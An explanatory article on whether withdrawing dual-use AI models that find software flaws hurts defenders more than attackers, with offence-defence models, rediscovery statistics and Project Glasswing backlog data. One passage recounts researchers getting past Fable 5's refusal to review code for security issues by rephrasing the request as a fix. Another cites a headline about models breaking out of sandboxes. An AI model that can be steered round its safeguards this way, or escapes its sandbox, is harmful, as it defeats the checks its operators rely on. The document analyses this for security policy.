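# When withdrawing a dual-use AI model hurts defenders more than attackers

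## What it means to withdraw an AI model that finds software flaws

Some AI models can read a program's source code and find mistakes that would let an intruder in. Software maintainers use these models to fix such mistakes, but attackers can use the same models to break in, so the models are called dual-use. Governments and AI companies sometimes respond to the danger by withdrawing a model, which means removing or sharply reducing access that people already have. On 12 June 2026, for example, a US order led the American AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days.

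Critics of the June order argued that a withdrawal meant to disarm attackers would largely disarm defenders instead. Security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, signed an open letter making that case, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the group. They argued, roughly, that if defenders are repairing a large number of flaws they found with the model and it disappears overnight, the repairs will slow down or stop, leaving known flaws unfixed. Any attackers who had the model would lose it too, but they would switch to another tool and keep working.

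The signatories have an interest in keeping such tools, so their word alone is weak evidence. The claim would also be false for a withdrawal that interrupted no repairs or left attackers without a comparable tool. Anyone checking it therefore has to examine each withdrawal separately, and needs some terms to do so.

### A flaw, a crash and an attack

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to break its security. The US standards agency NIST defines it slightly more broadly, as a known weakness in a system or its procedures that someone may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident.

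In an invented example, a small free library opens photographs, and a few hundred other programs include it. Every picture file starts with two numbers, the width and the height in pixels. The library multiplies them together and then by 4, because each pixel takes four bytes, and reserves that much memory. But it stores the result in a 32-bit number, which can go no higher than 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from zero. A file that declares a width of 65,536 and a height of 16,385 needs 4,295,229,440 bytes. The library's result wraps round to 262,144, so it reserves room for exactly one row. It then writes the other 16,384 rows over whatever lay next in memory.

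A picture file with those two numbers in it, which makes the program crash and does nothing else, is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. An exploit would be a picture whose surplus rows contain the exact bytes needed to make the program run the attacker's instructions. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take a lot of work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that a single serious bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs the code of web pages inside a sealed-off process, and an attacker has to chain several exploits together to get out of it. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits for the bugs it finds. Its engineers look at the kind of crash and assume that someone could exploit it with enough effort.

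A patch is the change to the code that removes the flaw. Between the discovery and the patch, the finder normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of the software privately and publishing the details later, usually by a set deadline. The finder keeps the details secret at first because knowledge of a flaw helps attackers whenever the people running the software have no remedy yet, according to the *CERT Guide to CVD*. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

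### From a suspicion to an installed patch

Remediation is the whole process of getting from a reported flaw to a repaired system. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the standard account, goes from discovery through reporting and validation to the remedy. AI models now do a large part of the work at some of these steps and very little at others, as can be seen by following the photo library's flaw through them.

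The model does the most during discovery. Mozilla's engineers in effect tell it that a certain part of the code contains a bug, and ask it to find the bug and build a test case. In the photo library, the model would identify the multiplication as a possible flaw, create an image file with dimensions chosen to trigger it, and confirm the flaw by running the library on that file and making it crash. Running the code helps rule out false alarms, which made the method impractical when Mozilla tried older models that only read the code.

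The output is still only a candidate, the term that Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses for any crash or hypothesis that nobody has triaged. A person has to confirm it. When Anthropic's Claude model found its first Firefox flaw, one researcher reproduced the crash on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues then reproduced it again. Anthropic recalls that by the time they had checked and submitted the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

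Next the library's maintainers have to decide whether the crash matters. According to VulnCheck, a security company, the questions they must answer include whether an attacker can reach the faulty component, whether someone has already reported the bug, and whether it falls outside what the project promises to protect. A camera app that opens only its own pictures would never open the malicious file, but a messaging app that opens pictures from strangers would. A model can draft answers to these questions, but the maintainers know which answers are right.

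Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the first report of a flaw private. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally reviews each finding before the company sends it, and the company attaches a draft patch if its tools have produced one. OpenAI also validates its findings before sending them.

The model's draft patch can stop the crash without fixing the flaw. Suppose the patch makes the photo library refuse any picture wider than 65,535 pixels. The proof of concept no longer crashes anything, and the patch looks finished. But a picture 65,535 pixels wide and 16,386 high still overflows the calculation, and a harmless panorama, 70,000 pixels by 1,000, no longer opens. A proper patch would use a larger integer type for the calculation and refuse only pictures that are too big.

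AI-written patches for real code often stop the attack without fixing the bug correctly. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) tested AI models on 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects. With Claude Opus 4.7, 90.2% of the patches stopped the proof of concept, but only 60.7% passed the tests that the projects' developers had written for their own fixes. In one example, a cautious patch to a PHP function that produces lists of numbers stops the crash but also rejects mixtures of numbers and text that the language is supposed to accept. The pass rate on developers' tests rose with each model generation tested, and stronger models have come out since, so the gap has probably narrowed. As long as a gap remains, someone who knows the project has to read the patch.

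The maintainers then test the fix with the old proof of concept and the project's ordinary tests, and publish a new version. The few hundred programs that include the library each have to adopt that version, and their users have to install the update. A model can speed up parts of this process, but it cannot make a hospital restart its computers to apply an update. Mozilla's 2026 effort needed more than 100 people to contribute code, and others to test fixes and manage releases. The backlog is made up of flaws waiting at any stage of this process, and it can be large. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

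### Why the same ability serves both sides

Defenders use the crashing picture twice, first to confirm the flaw and then to check the patch. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the standard description of repair, in which testers run a demonstration of the flaw against the patched program to show that nobody can trigger the flaw any more, and run the ordinary tests to show that everything else still works. An attacker can run the same file against an unpatched copy of the program to learn where to start. Most copies may remain unpatched for some time after a patch comes out.

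Some defenders want to see a working exploit, not only a crash. *VulnRepairEval* (2025), a test of how well AI models repair flaws, counts a repair as a success only if it stops an actual exploit, on the grounds that passing tests shows that a program runs but not that it is safe. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had Anthropic's Mythos Preview model chain minor bugs together and write code to see whether they were exploitable.

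Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the research paper behind the June order at Anthropic's request and describes it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and it refused. They asked it to fix the code instead, and it did. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris calls this the "find, fix, and test loop" that defenders run every day, and concludes that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

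That seems right for the crashing picture, but it is harder to accept for everything these models can do. A maintainer who wants to correct the sum in the photo library doesn't need a finished exploit, let alone a chain of them that takes over a phone, and Mozilla repaired hundreds of bugs generally without building such things. A company could therefore block the models from building finished exploits without hindering most defenders much, though Cloudflare's engineers might disagree. Blocking attackers from getting proofs of concept and patch tests, however, would also block repairs.

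### Ways of taking a model away

Withdrawal covers several different acts, which do different damage. The bluntest is a government order. The June order barred foreign nationals from the two models but did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company can also shut a model down without an order, after an accident or a change of business plan. Withdrawals by government order and by company choice look the same to customers, and SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* advises security teams to count both among their supply risks.

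Tightening a model's filters is a partial withdrawal, and it is harder to notice than a full one. A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and adjusts that margin over time. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the customer is still billed for Fable 5 but can't use it for that task. Filters can also be loosened. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

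A company or a government may also limit access to vetted users, meaning organisations whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. In June, Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations before anyone else had it. Vetted users lose nothing, but most of the people who maintain software are not among them. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that she expects most organisations will never qualify.

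Scheduled retirement is a mild form of withdrawal. AI companies routinely switch off old models on a date announced in advance, usually when a better model is already on sale. Hardly anyone calls this a security problem, which suggests that the harm depends more on how a model is withdrawn than on the loss itself.

All of these work because the models are hosted. The model runs on the company's computers or a cloud provider's, customers send it text over the internet, and the company can block or filter any request. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can copy the files and run them. A government can forbid the next release, and a cloud provider can stop renting out its own copy, but neither can take back the files that people have already downloaded. Filters can't be enforced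 on those copies either, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

### Three questions for any withdrawal

Whether a withdrawal fits the critics' claim depends on what repair work it interrupted, what each side could use instead, and how much notice the defenders got.

How much work a withdrawal interrupts depends on how many repairs were waiting for the model and how many for a person, so the size of the backlog is a poor guide. If the photo library's maintainers lose the model after the report has arrived, they still have the crashing picture and a draft patch, and they can finish by hand. They lose more if the model is still testing their fourth attempt at a patch. A team that used the model only to search stops getting new findings, while its known flaws wait for people as they did before. Some maintainers had even asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed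 time to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). For them, a pause in the search might have been a relief.

When a model is withdrawn, attackers and defenders can both switch to another tool. Critics of the June order stressed that other models could find the same flaws, so attackers had lost little. But defenders can use those models too, and Mozilla's engineers found it trivial to swap one model for another once their own system for handling bugs was in place. Withdrawal therefore hurts defenders more only if the two sides differ in how well or how quickly they can replace the model. Attackers may have better substitutes, perhaps because they will run a model that a bank's lawyers would not approve, or defenders may take longer to switch.

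Notice is the easiest of the three to measure. By Anthropic's count, the high- and critical-severity bugs that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, so a month's warning would let a team finish most of the work it had started and test a replacement model for the rest. It would also give attackers with access a month to use the model before losing it, which is the best argument for withdrawing it without warning. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in June 2026, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and it took effect immediately.

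## When a withdrawal helps attackers more than defenders

Withdrawing an AI model takes the same tool away from attackers and defenders, but it needn't weaken them equally. Political scientists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. They first used the term for armies trying to capture territory, and researchers later applied it to computer attacks. Its meaning has since loosened, and Andrew Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that it can refer to spending, the extent of damage or difficulty. Lohn argues that working out how to push the balance further towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours. For a withdrawal, that means comparing the outcomes with and without it.

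### When both sides search less

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models who gains when an attacker and a defender both get better at finding flaws in a program. In the model, the program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker wants zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, and finds A × (N − D) / N of them on average.

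In a program with 10 flaws, if each side finds 2, the attacker has 1.6 zero-days on average. If each finds 5, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds 8, the number drops back to 1.6, and if both find all 10, it is zero. Equal improvements therefore help the attacker at first, because the defender has missed many flaws, and later help the defender, because few missed flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is far more than twice as useful when it covers the whole border as when it covers half.

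Withdrawing a model can reduce the number of vulnerabilities each side finds. If both sides drop from 8 finds to 4, the attacker's zero-days rise from 1.6 to 2.4, but if both drop from 4 to 2, they fall from 2.4 to 1.6. So a withdrawal that weakens both sides equally can still favour either one, depending on how thoroughly the defenders were searching beforehand. If only the defender drops from 8 to 4, the attacker's zero-days rise from 1.6 to 4.8.

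Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win clearly if their tools ever found the great majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that automation will help defence more in the long run but give attackers opportunities in the short run. If these predictions are right, withdrawing a model becomes more harmful to defenders as models improve.

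But the model treats a flaw as safe once the defender finds it, and most of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November 2026 still had no known patch. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might overlap in the flaws they find more than people working by hand do. They count this overlap as good for the defender, because a flaw that both sides know about isn't a zero-day. With a large backlog of unpatched flaws, though, the overlap is bad for the defender, because an attacker who runs a similar AI model over the same code is likely to find the flaws that are still waiting for a patch.

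### What attackers would have had anyway

Critics of the June order pointed out that attackers could use other models. Others had made a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) starts from that dispute and gives a general account of when publishing dangerous research makes people safer. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on the same two questions about defenders, and on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists and how hard it is to spread.

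For software flaws, most of these factors favor defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch closes the hole completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw without help. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 discovery about door locks, in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no cheap remedy because the owners would have had to replace the locks by hand.

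Withdrawing a model is roughly the reverse of publication, except that people keep what they have already found with the model. Most of the same questions apply, and two of Shevlane and Dafoe's answers are awkward for the critics. The first is a warning against considering only the most capable attackers, such as a state intelligence agency, which may have its own tools and lose almost nothing. Published knowledge is most useful to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. For a model that finds flaws, this zone presumably includes criminals who can adapt an exploit but couldn't find a new flaw in a browser, and they might lose a great deal from a withdrawal.

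Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A government could similarly argue that if a rival model is on sale, it should be restricted too. That argument only works if the government then restricts the rival model, and the June order covered two models from one company.

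"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research is more often harmful than publishing software flaws, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. A model that finds software flaws is an exception, since programmers can fix the flaws it exposes. How much that helps depends on whether they fix them before attackers find them.

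### How often two people find the same flaw

Leaving flaws in a backlog would do little harm if attackers never found them. Researchers have argued for two decades about how often a second party independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows about, which is called rediscovery.

The sceptical case comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Imagine a well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting leads to a patch and a public notice, which also tells attackers where to look while many machines are still unpatched. Call the damage from that C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the flaw too, with probability p. In that case the attacker exploits it in secret for a while, causing damage C_priv, and after that the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting therefore reduces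 the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

With p at 10%, secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public wave. Rescorla thought this unlikely, because an attacker who often uses a secret flaw will eventually hit a monitored machine. Some observers estimate that the average time before a leak is about a month.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked at whether people were using up the supply of flaws. If they were, discoveries in a given version of a program should become rarer as it ages. Among flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. Even on the reading of the data most favourable to flaw-hunting, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla inferred that the supply was very large and that two people searching it would rarely find the same flaw.

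Thor Lancelot Simon, citing a lot of experience, objected on a mailing list that others are likely to find the same bugs one person finds. Rescorla conceded that the question was open and hadn't been studied enough.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) used Microsoft's security bulletins to estimate how often people independently find the same flaw. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them, or 7.69%, at least two people had found the flaw independently while Microsoft was still working on the patch. The true number was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report. Ozment thought people find the same flaws partly because they use similar tools and follow fashions. In three months of 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics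 libraries. Several people might have found a flaw like the invented one described earlier, an integer overflow in a photo library, that autumn.

The supply of flaws also shrank, though slowly. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws through seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start became less frequent, but those flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. The study couldn't adjust for how hard people were looking. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer programmers didn't necessarily write safer code.

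Two larger studies came out in 2017. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% had a second discoverer, with rates from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Its first version gave Chrome a higher rate because it counted duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing system and repeat reports from the same person. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used much rarer data, the records of more than 200 zero-day exploits collected between 2002 and 2016. It estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. The figure was 0.87% after 90 days, according to CyberScoop, and 40% after 14 years.

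The estimates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to software makers, including many that were probably easy to find. The flaws in the RAND data were useful enough that someone had built exploits from them, so they were probably harder to find. Neither study could count cases where a second party found a flaw and kept it secret, as an attacker would.

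Even the higher average doesn't refute Rescorla's inequality by itself, because with p at 12.7%, secret attacks would still have to do about seven times as much damage as public ones. Automatic updates probably weaken the argument more, because they reduce the damage that follows a public notice. All these figures date from before attackers could use an AI model to search for vulnerabilities, so the rates for 2026 are probably higher, though the old data can't show by how much.

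### A race for a thousand known flaws

A simple model can show how repair speed and rediscovery combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Defenders have a backlog of 1,000 known flaws. Each day they repair any given flaw with probability r, and attackers find it with probability a. Treating both as constant rates, the chance that attackers get to a flaw before the defenders have repaired it is

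a / (a + r).

If r is 0.02, so that a repair takes 50 days on average, and a is 0.002, attackers reach 0.002 / 0.022, or 9.1%, of the flaws first, which is 91 flaws. That share is close to Ozment's 7.69% for Microsoft. The attackers' daily rate, a, is about twelve times the one implied by the RAND figure of 5.7% a year, on the assumption that AI has made attackers faster.

Now someone withdraws a model that both sides were using. The rates drop to r′ for defenders and a′ for attackers, and the attackers' share becomes a′ / (a′ + r′). This is larger than before exactly when a′/r′ is larger than a/r. Rearranged, the withdrawal harms defenders when

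a′/a > r′/r.

A withdrawal does harm if attackers keep a larger fraction of their speed than defenders keep of theirs. The sides' initial speeds affect the size of the effect, but not whether it is helpful or harmful.

Suppose defenders keep 50% of their speed after a permanent withdrawal, because other tools are worse at testing patches or take time to set up. If attackers keep 80% of theirs, they reach 138 flaws, 47 more than before the withdrawal. If they keep only 30%, they reach 57, so the withdrawal helps defenders. If they also keep 50%, the number of flaws they reach doesn't change.

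The same rule applies to a temporary withdrawal, but the effect is smaller. The table shows how many flaws attackers reach first if the model comes back after 18 days, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, and both sides then return to full speed.

| Case (defenders keep 50% of their speed) | First 18 days | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withdrawal, both sides at full speed | 30 | 61 | 91 |
| 18 days, attackers keep 80% | 26 | 74 | 100 |
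| Permanent, attackers keep 80% | 26 | 112 | 138 |
| 18 days, attackers keep 30% | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Permanent, attackers keep 30% | 10 | 47 | 57 |

If attackers keep 80% of their speed, the 18-day withdrawal raises the total number of flaws they reach from 91 to 100, even though they reach fewer during the withdrawal itself (26 instead of 30). Defenders repair only 162 flaws in those 18 days instead of 297. This leaves 812 flaws open when the model returns, instead of 673, and attackers later find some of the extra ones. Counting attacks during a withdrawal is therefore a poor way to judge it.

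*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a related result for a different problem, in which an intruder must get past several layers of defence before anyone notices. The risk there also depends on the two sides' relative speed, and small changes in the ratio of their speeds make as much difference as exponential changes in the number of attacks.

The same arithmetic explains the appeal of giving defenders a new model first. If defenders have it for 35 days before attackers do, and attackers find nothing in the meantime, defenders repair half the backlog in that time and attackers end up with about 45 flaws instead of 91. Shevlane and Dafoe had already suggested circulating some tools only among trusted researchers, so that a release would favour defence. The benefit depends on which defenders get the model early. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025),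 which is about organisations that adopt new defences late, notes that some firms will pay heavily for the most advanced cyber defences. Giving such firms early access protects a small hospital only if the hospital also gets the patches.

### What the model leaves out

The table shows who reaches each flaw first, but not how long attackers can then use it. If defenders don't speed up repairs after attackers find a flaw, it stays open for another 50 days on average with defenders at full speed, and 100 days at half speed. In the permanent case where attackers keep 30% of their speed, 57 flaws stay open for an average of 100 days each, or about 5,700 days of exposure in total. Without the withdrawal, 91 flaws stay open for an average of 50 days each, or about 4,550 days. By this measure the withdrawal does harm after all, and it would help only if attackers fell below about 24% of their speed.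 In practice defenders hurry once they see an attack, so the real threshold is probably between 24% and 50%.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) similarly emphasizes speed. In its model, a defender divides effort between discovery and response, and an attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan is to put all the extra money into faster response. Compared with spending only on discovery, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan is to invest in both. If AI is making attacks cheap, losing repair speed hurts defenders more than losing some ability to search.

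The simple model assumes that attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is repaired, but a published patch shows them what it fixes, and some machines will not install it for months. Building an exploit takes a median of 22 days once someone has found a usable flaw, according to Ablon and Bogart. Slower repair postpones some of these attacks but rarely prevents them, because the flaws in a backlog will normally get a patch and a public notice eventually. In the meantime, attackers may find the flaws in secret and exploit them both before and after the patches come out. Rescorla's argument is much stronger for flaws that nobody has reported and that attackers might never find.

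The model also assumes that every flaw is equally harmful. A sensible team repairs the worst flaws first, so a withdrawal in the first week leaves dangerous ones open, while one in the sixth month mostly delays minor repairs. Herr and colleagues found that for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. A constant rediscovery rate therefore understates the harm of interrupting work on fresh reports and overstates it for old ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* observes that there are more flaws available than attackers can exploit, so the nine extra flaws in the 18-day case might lead to no extra attacks, or to a very bad one if one of them is in a widely used library.

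### Would a pause in discovery help?

The model starts with flaws that defenders already know, but most of the argument for withdrawal is about flaws they haven't found. Withdrawing the AI model might also give the maintainers who asked for slower reports a chance to catch up.

Suppose a team can repair 5 flaws a week and has 200 waiting, which is 40 weeks of work. A model reports another 20 each week. If the model is withdrawn for 18 days, the team receives about 50 fewer reports and repairs just as many flaws as before. It may repair more, because it spends less time reading and confirming reports. Deadlines are another reason to want fewer reports. Under its 2000 policy, CERT/CC gave software makers 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, with extensions for difficult cases. A team with a 40-week backlog would miss that deadline for most new reports.

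But the 50 unreported flaws are still in the code, and attackers can still look for them. One of those flaws might be worse than anything in the queue, in which case the team would spend those weeks repairing less serious ones. A longer list is useful even if the team can't finish it, because the team can choose to repair the worst flaws first.

In the earlier example of a backlog of 1,000 flaws, suppose an 18-day withdrawal affects only the search for new flaws, attackers keep 80% of their speed, and the relief lets defenders repair flaws 10% faster while it lasts. Attackers then reach 83 of the known flaws instead of 91, which is 8 fewer. But for every 100 discoveries by defenders that the pause delays by the full 18 days, attackers reach two or three more flaws than they otherwise would. The pause therefore helps defenders overall if it delays fewer than about 300 discoveries. It could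 easily be worthwhile if the model is slower or the team more overworked.

This holds only if the withdrawal doesn't slow repairs. If the team also used the model to write and test patches, it loses that help just when it was supposed to catch up. With repairs at half speed, the total was 100.

Maintainers can get some of the relief without losing the model by asking whoever runs the search to delay reports for a few weeks or send only the serious ones. Attackers would still work at full speed, so the benefit in the example would shrink from 8 flaws to about 3, but the team could keep using the model to test its patches.

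## Project Glasswing and the flaws waiting for repair

The repair rate of a real backlog isn't known, but the backlog of flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing is unusually well documented. It has been growing since the project launched on 7 April 2026. The programme gave selected defenders Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic publicly tracks what happens to the open-source flaws it reports, and its counts allow a rough estimate of how much repair a withdrawal could interrupt.

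### Two streams of findings

About 50 organisations had the model at first. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). These partners mainly searched software they build or run. After a month, most had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, more than ten thousand in all by Anthropic's count. Another 150 or so organisations were due to join, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, ten days before the US order.

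Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can measure only this part of the work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, nothing appears in Anthropic's public record.

Partners at first had to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Critics objected that this could leave smaller organisations open to attack. In May, amid pressure from lawmakers, Anthropic relaxed the rule and let partners share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices. One of those lawmakers, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz,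 2026).

Anthropic hired six outside security firms to review findings from the open-source stream. A firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Someone also checks whether a fix already exists. But Anthropic sends many findings to maintainers without this review, sometimes at their request, and these may include false alarms. By 22 May it had sent 1,129 findings this way, which was most of the reports it had sent.

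### Where the open-source flaws wait

The table tracks open-source findings of all severities on two dates. The figures are Anthropic's, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the May counts for review and acknowledgement.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 |
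| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", which has misled some readers. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, noted on a security mailing list that Anthropic means it has told the maintainers, not the public.

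The 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the findings that the firms reviewed, which by November were 17% of the candidates, and the firms prioritize those that look serious. A bug counts as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers will never fix it. Nobody knows what share of the other 31,590 candidates is real.

In May, Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate flaws were of high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic projected that the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 real flaws of that severity, assuming the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

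Maintainers seem to repair the worst flaws first. Of the 1,596 flaws reported by May, Anthropic estimated that 530 were of high or critical severity. Maintainers had patched 75 of those (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its length suggests, though 455 serious flaws were still open.

In the 164 days between the May and November counts, the firms reviewed 4,476 findings, about 27 a day, and maintainers released 532 patches, a little more than three a day. At that pace, the firms would have needed about two years to review the candidates still unreviewed in May. If the search had stopped for 18 days, nobody reviewing or patching flaws would have run out of work. If every maintainer had stopped patching for 18 days, which no withdrawal would cause, about 58 patches would have come out late.

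That means the harm to open-source repairs was small, even if the true pace was two or three times higher because Anthropic missed some patches. It doesn't cover the partners, who had direct access to the model and found far more flaws. In October, Anthropic put their total at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, with another 5,500 from its own open-source scans up to October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that more than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The totals are based on a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

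Those are counts of flaws found and verified, and they can't be compared with the 629 patches to get a repair rate. If losing a model seriously harmed Glasswing's defenders, most of the harm would have been among the partners, where there is the least public information.

### Not enough people

Everyone involved agrees that people are the bottleneck. Anthropic says that independent human review is the rate-limiting step, and that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they haven't had the capacity to report. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the programme had not yet reduced the risk enough.

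The load on maintainers has grown since some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers had responded to 91% of the reports they received as of May, and 71% as of November. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November, which may account for some of the drop, but a growing backlog of unread reports is the more likely explanation.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner on 8 October, when outside firms and staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. To get past this backlog, Anthropic sends projects that sign up the model's reports as soon as it has scanned their code, without human review. Maintainers have to check the reports instead, so Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports, and acknowledges that many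 others are overwhelmed.

### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One reader replied that Schneier couldn't know that either without the missing data, which seems fair.

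Anthropic offers outsiders a partial check on its findings. For each one, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description that would change if anyone altered the text. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written that description by the date it published the hash. A match doesn't prove that the finding was important, and the hashes reveal nothing about the flaws that are still secret.

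In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure window, some projects had patched flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies, because every flaw in the May count had passed 90 days by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches released by November had been for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have repaired only 39% of them. (The true figure could be a little higher, since the May count may include duplicates that Anthropic has since removed.) The remaining explanations are overload, unannounced patches, and a possibility Anthropic didn't list, that many of the reports aren't worth a maintainer's time.

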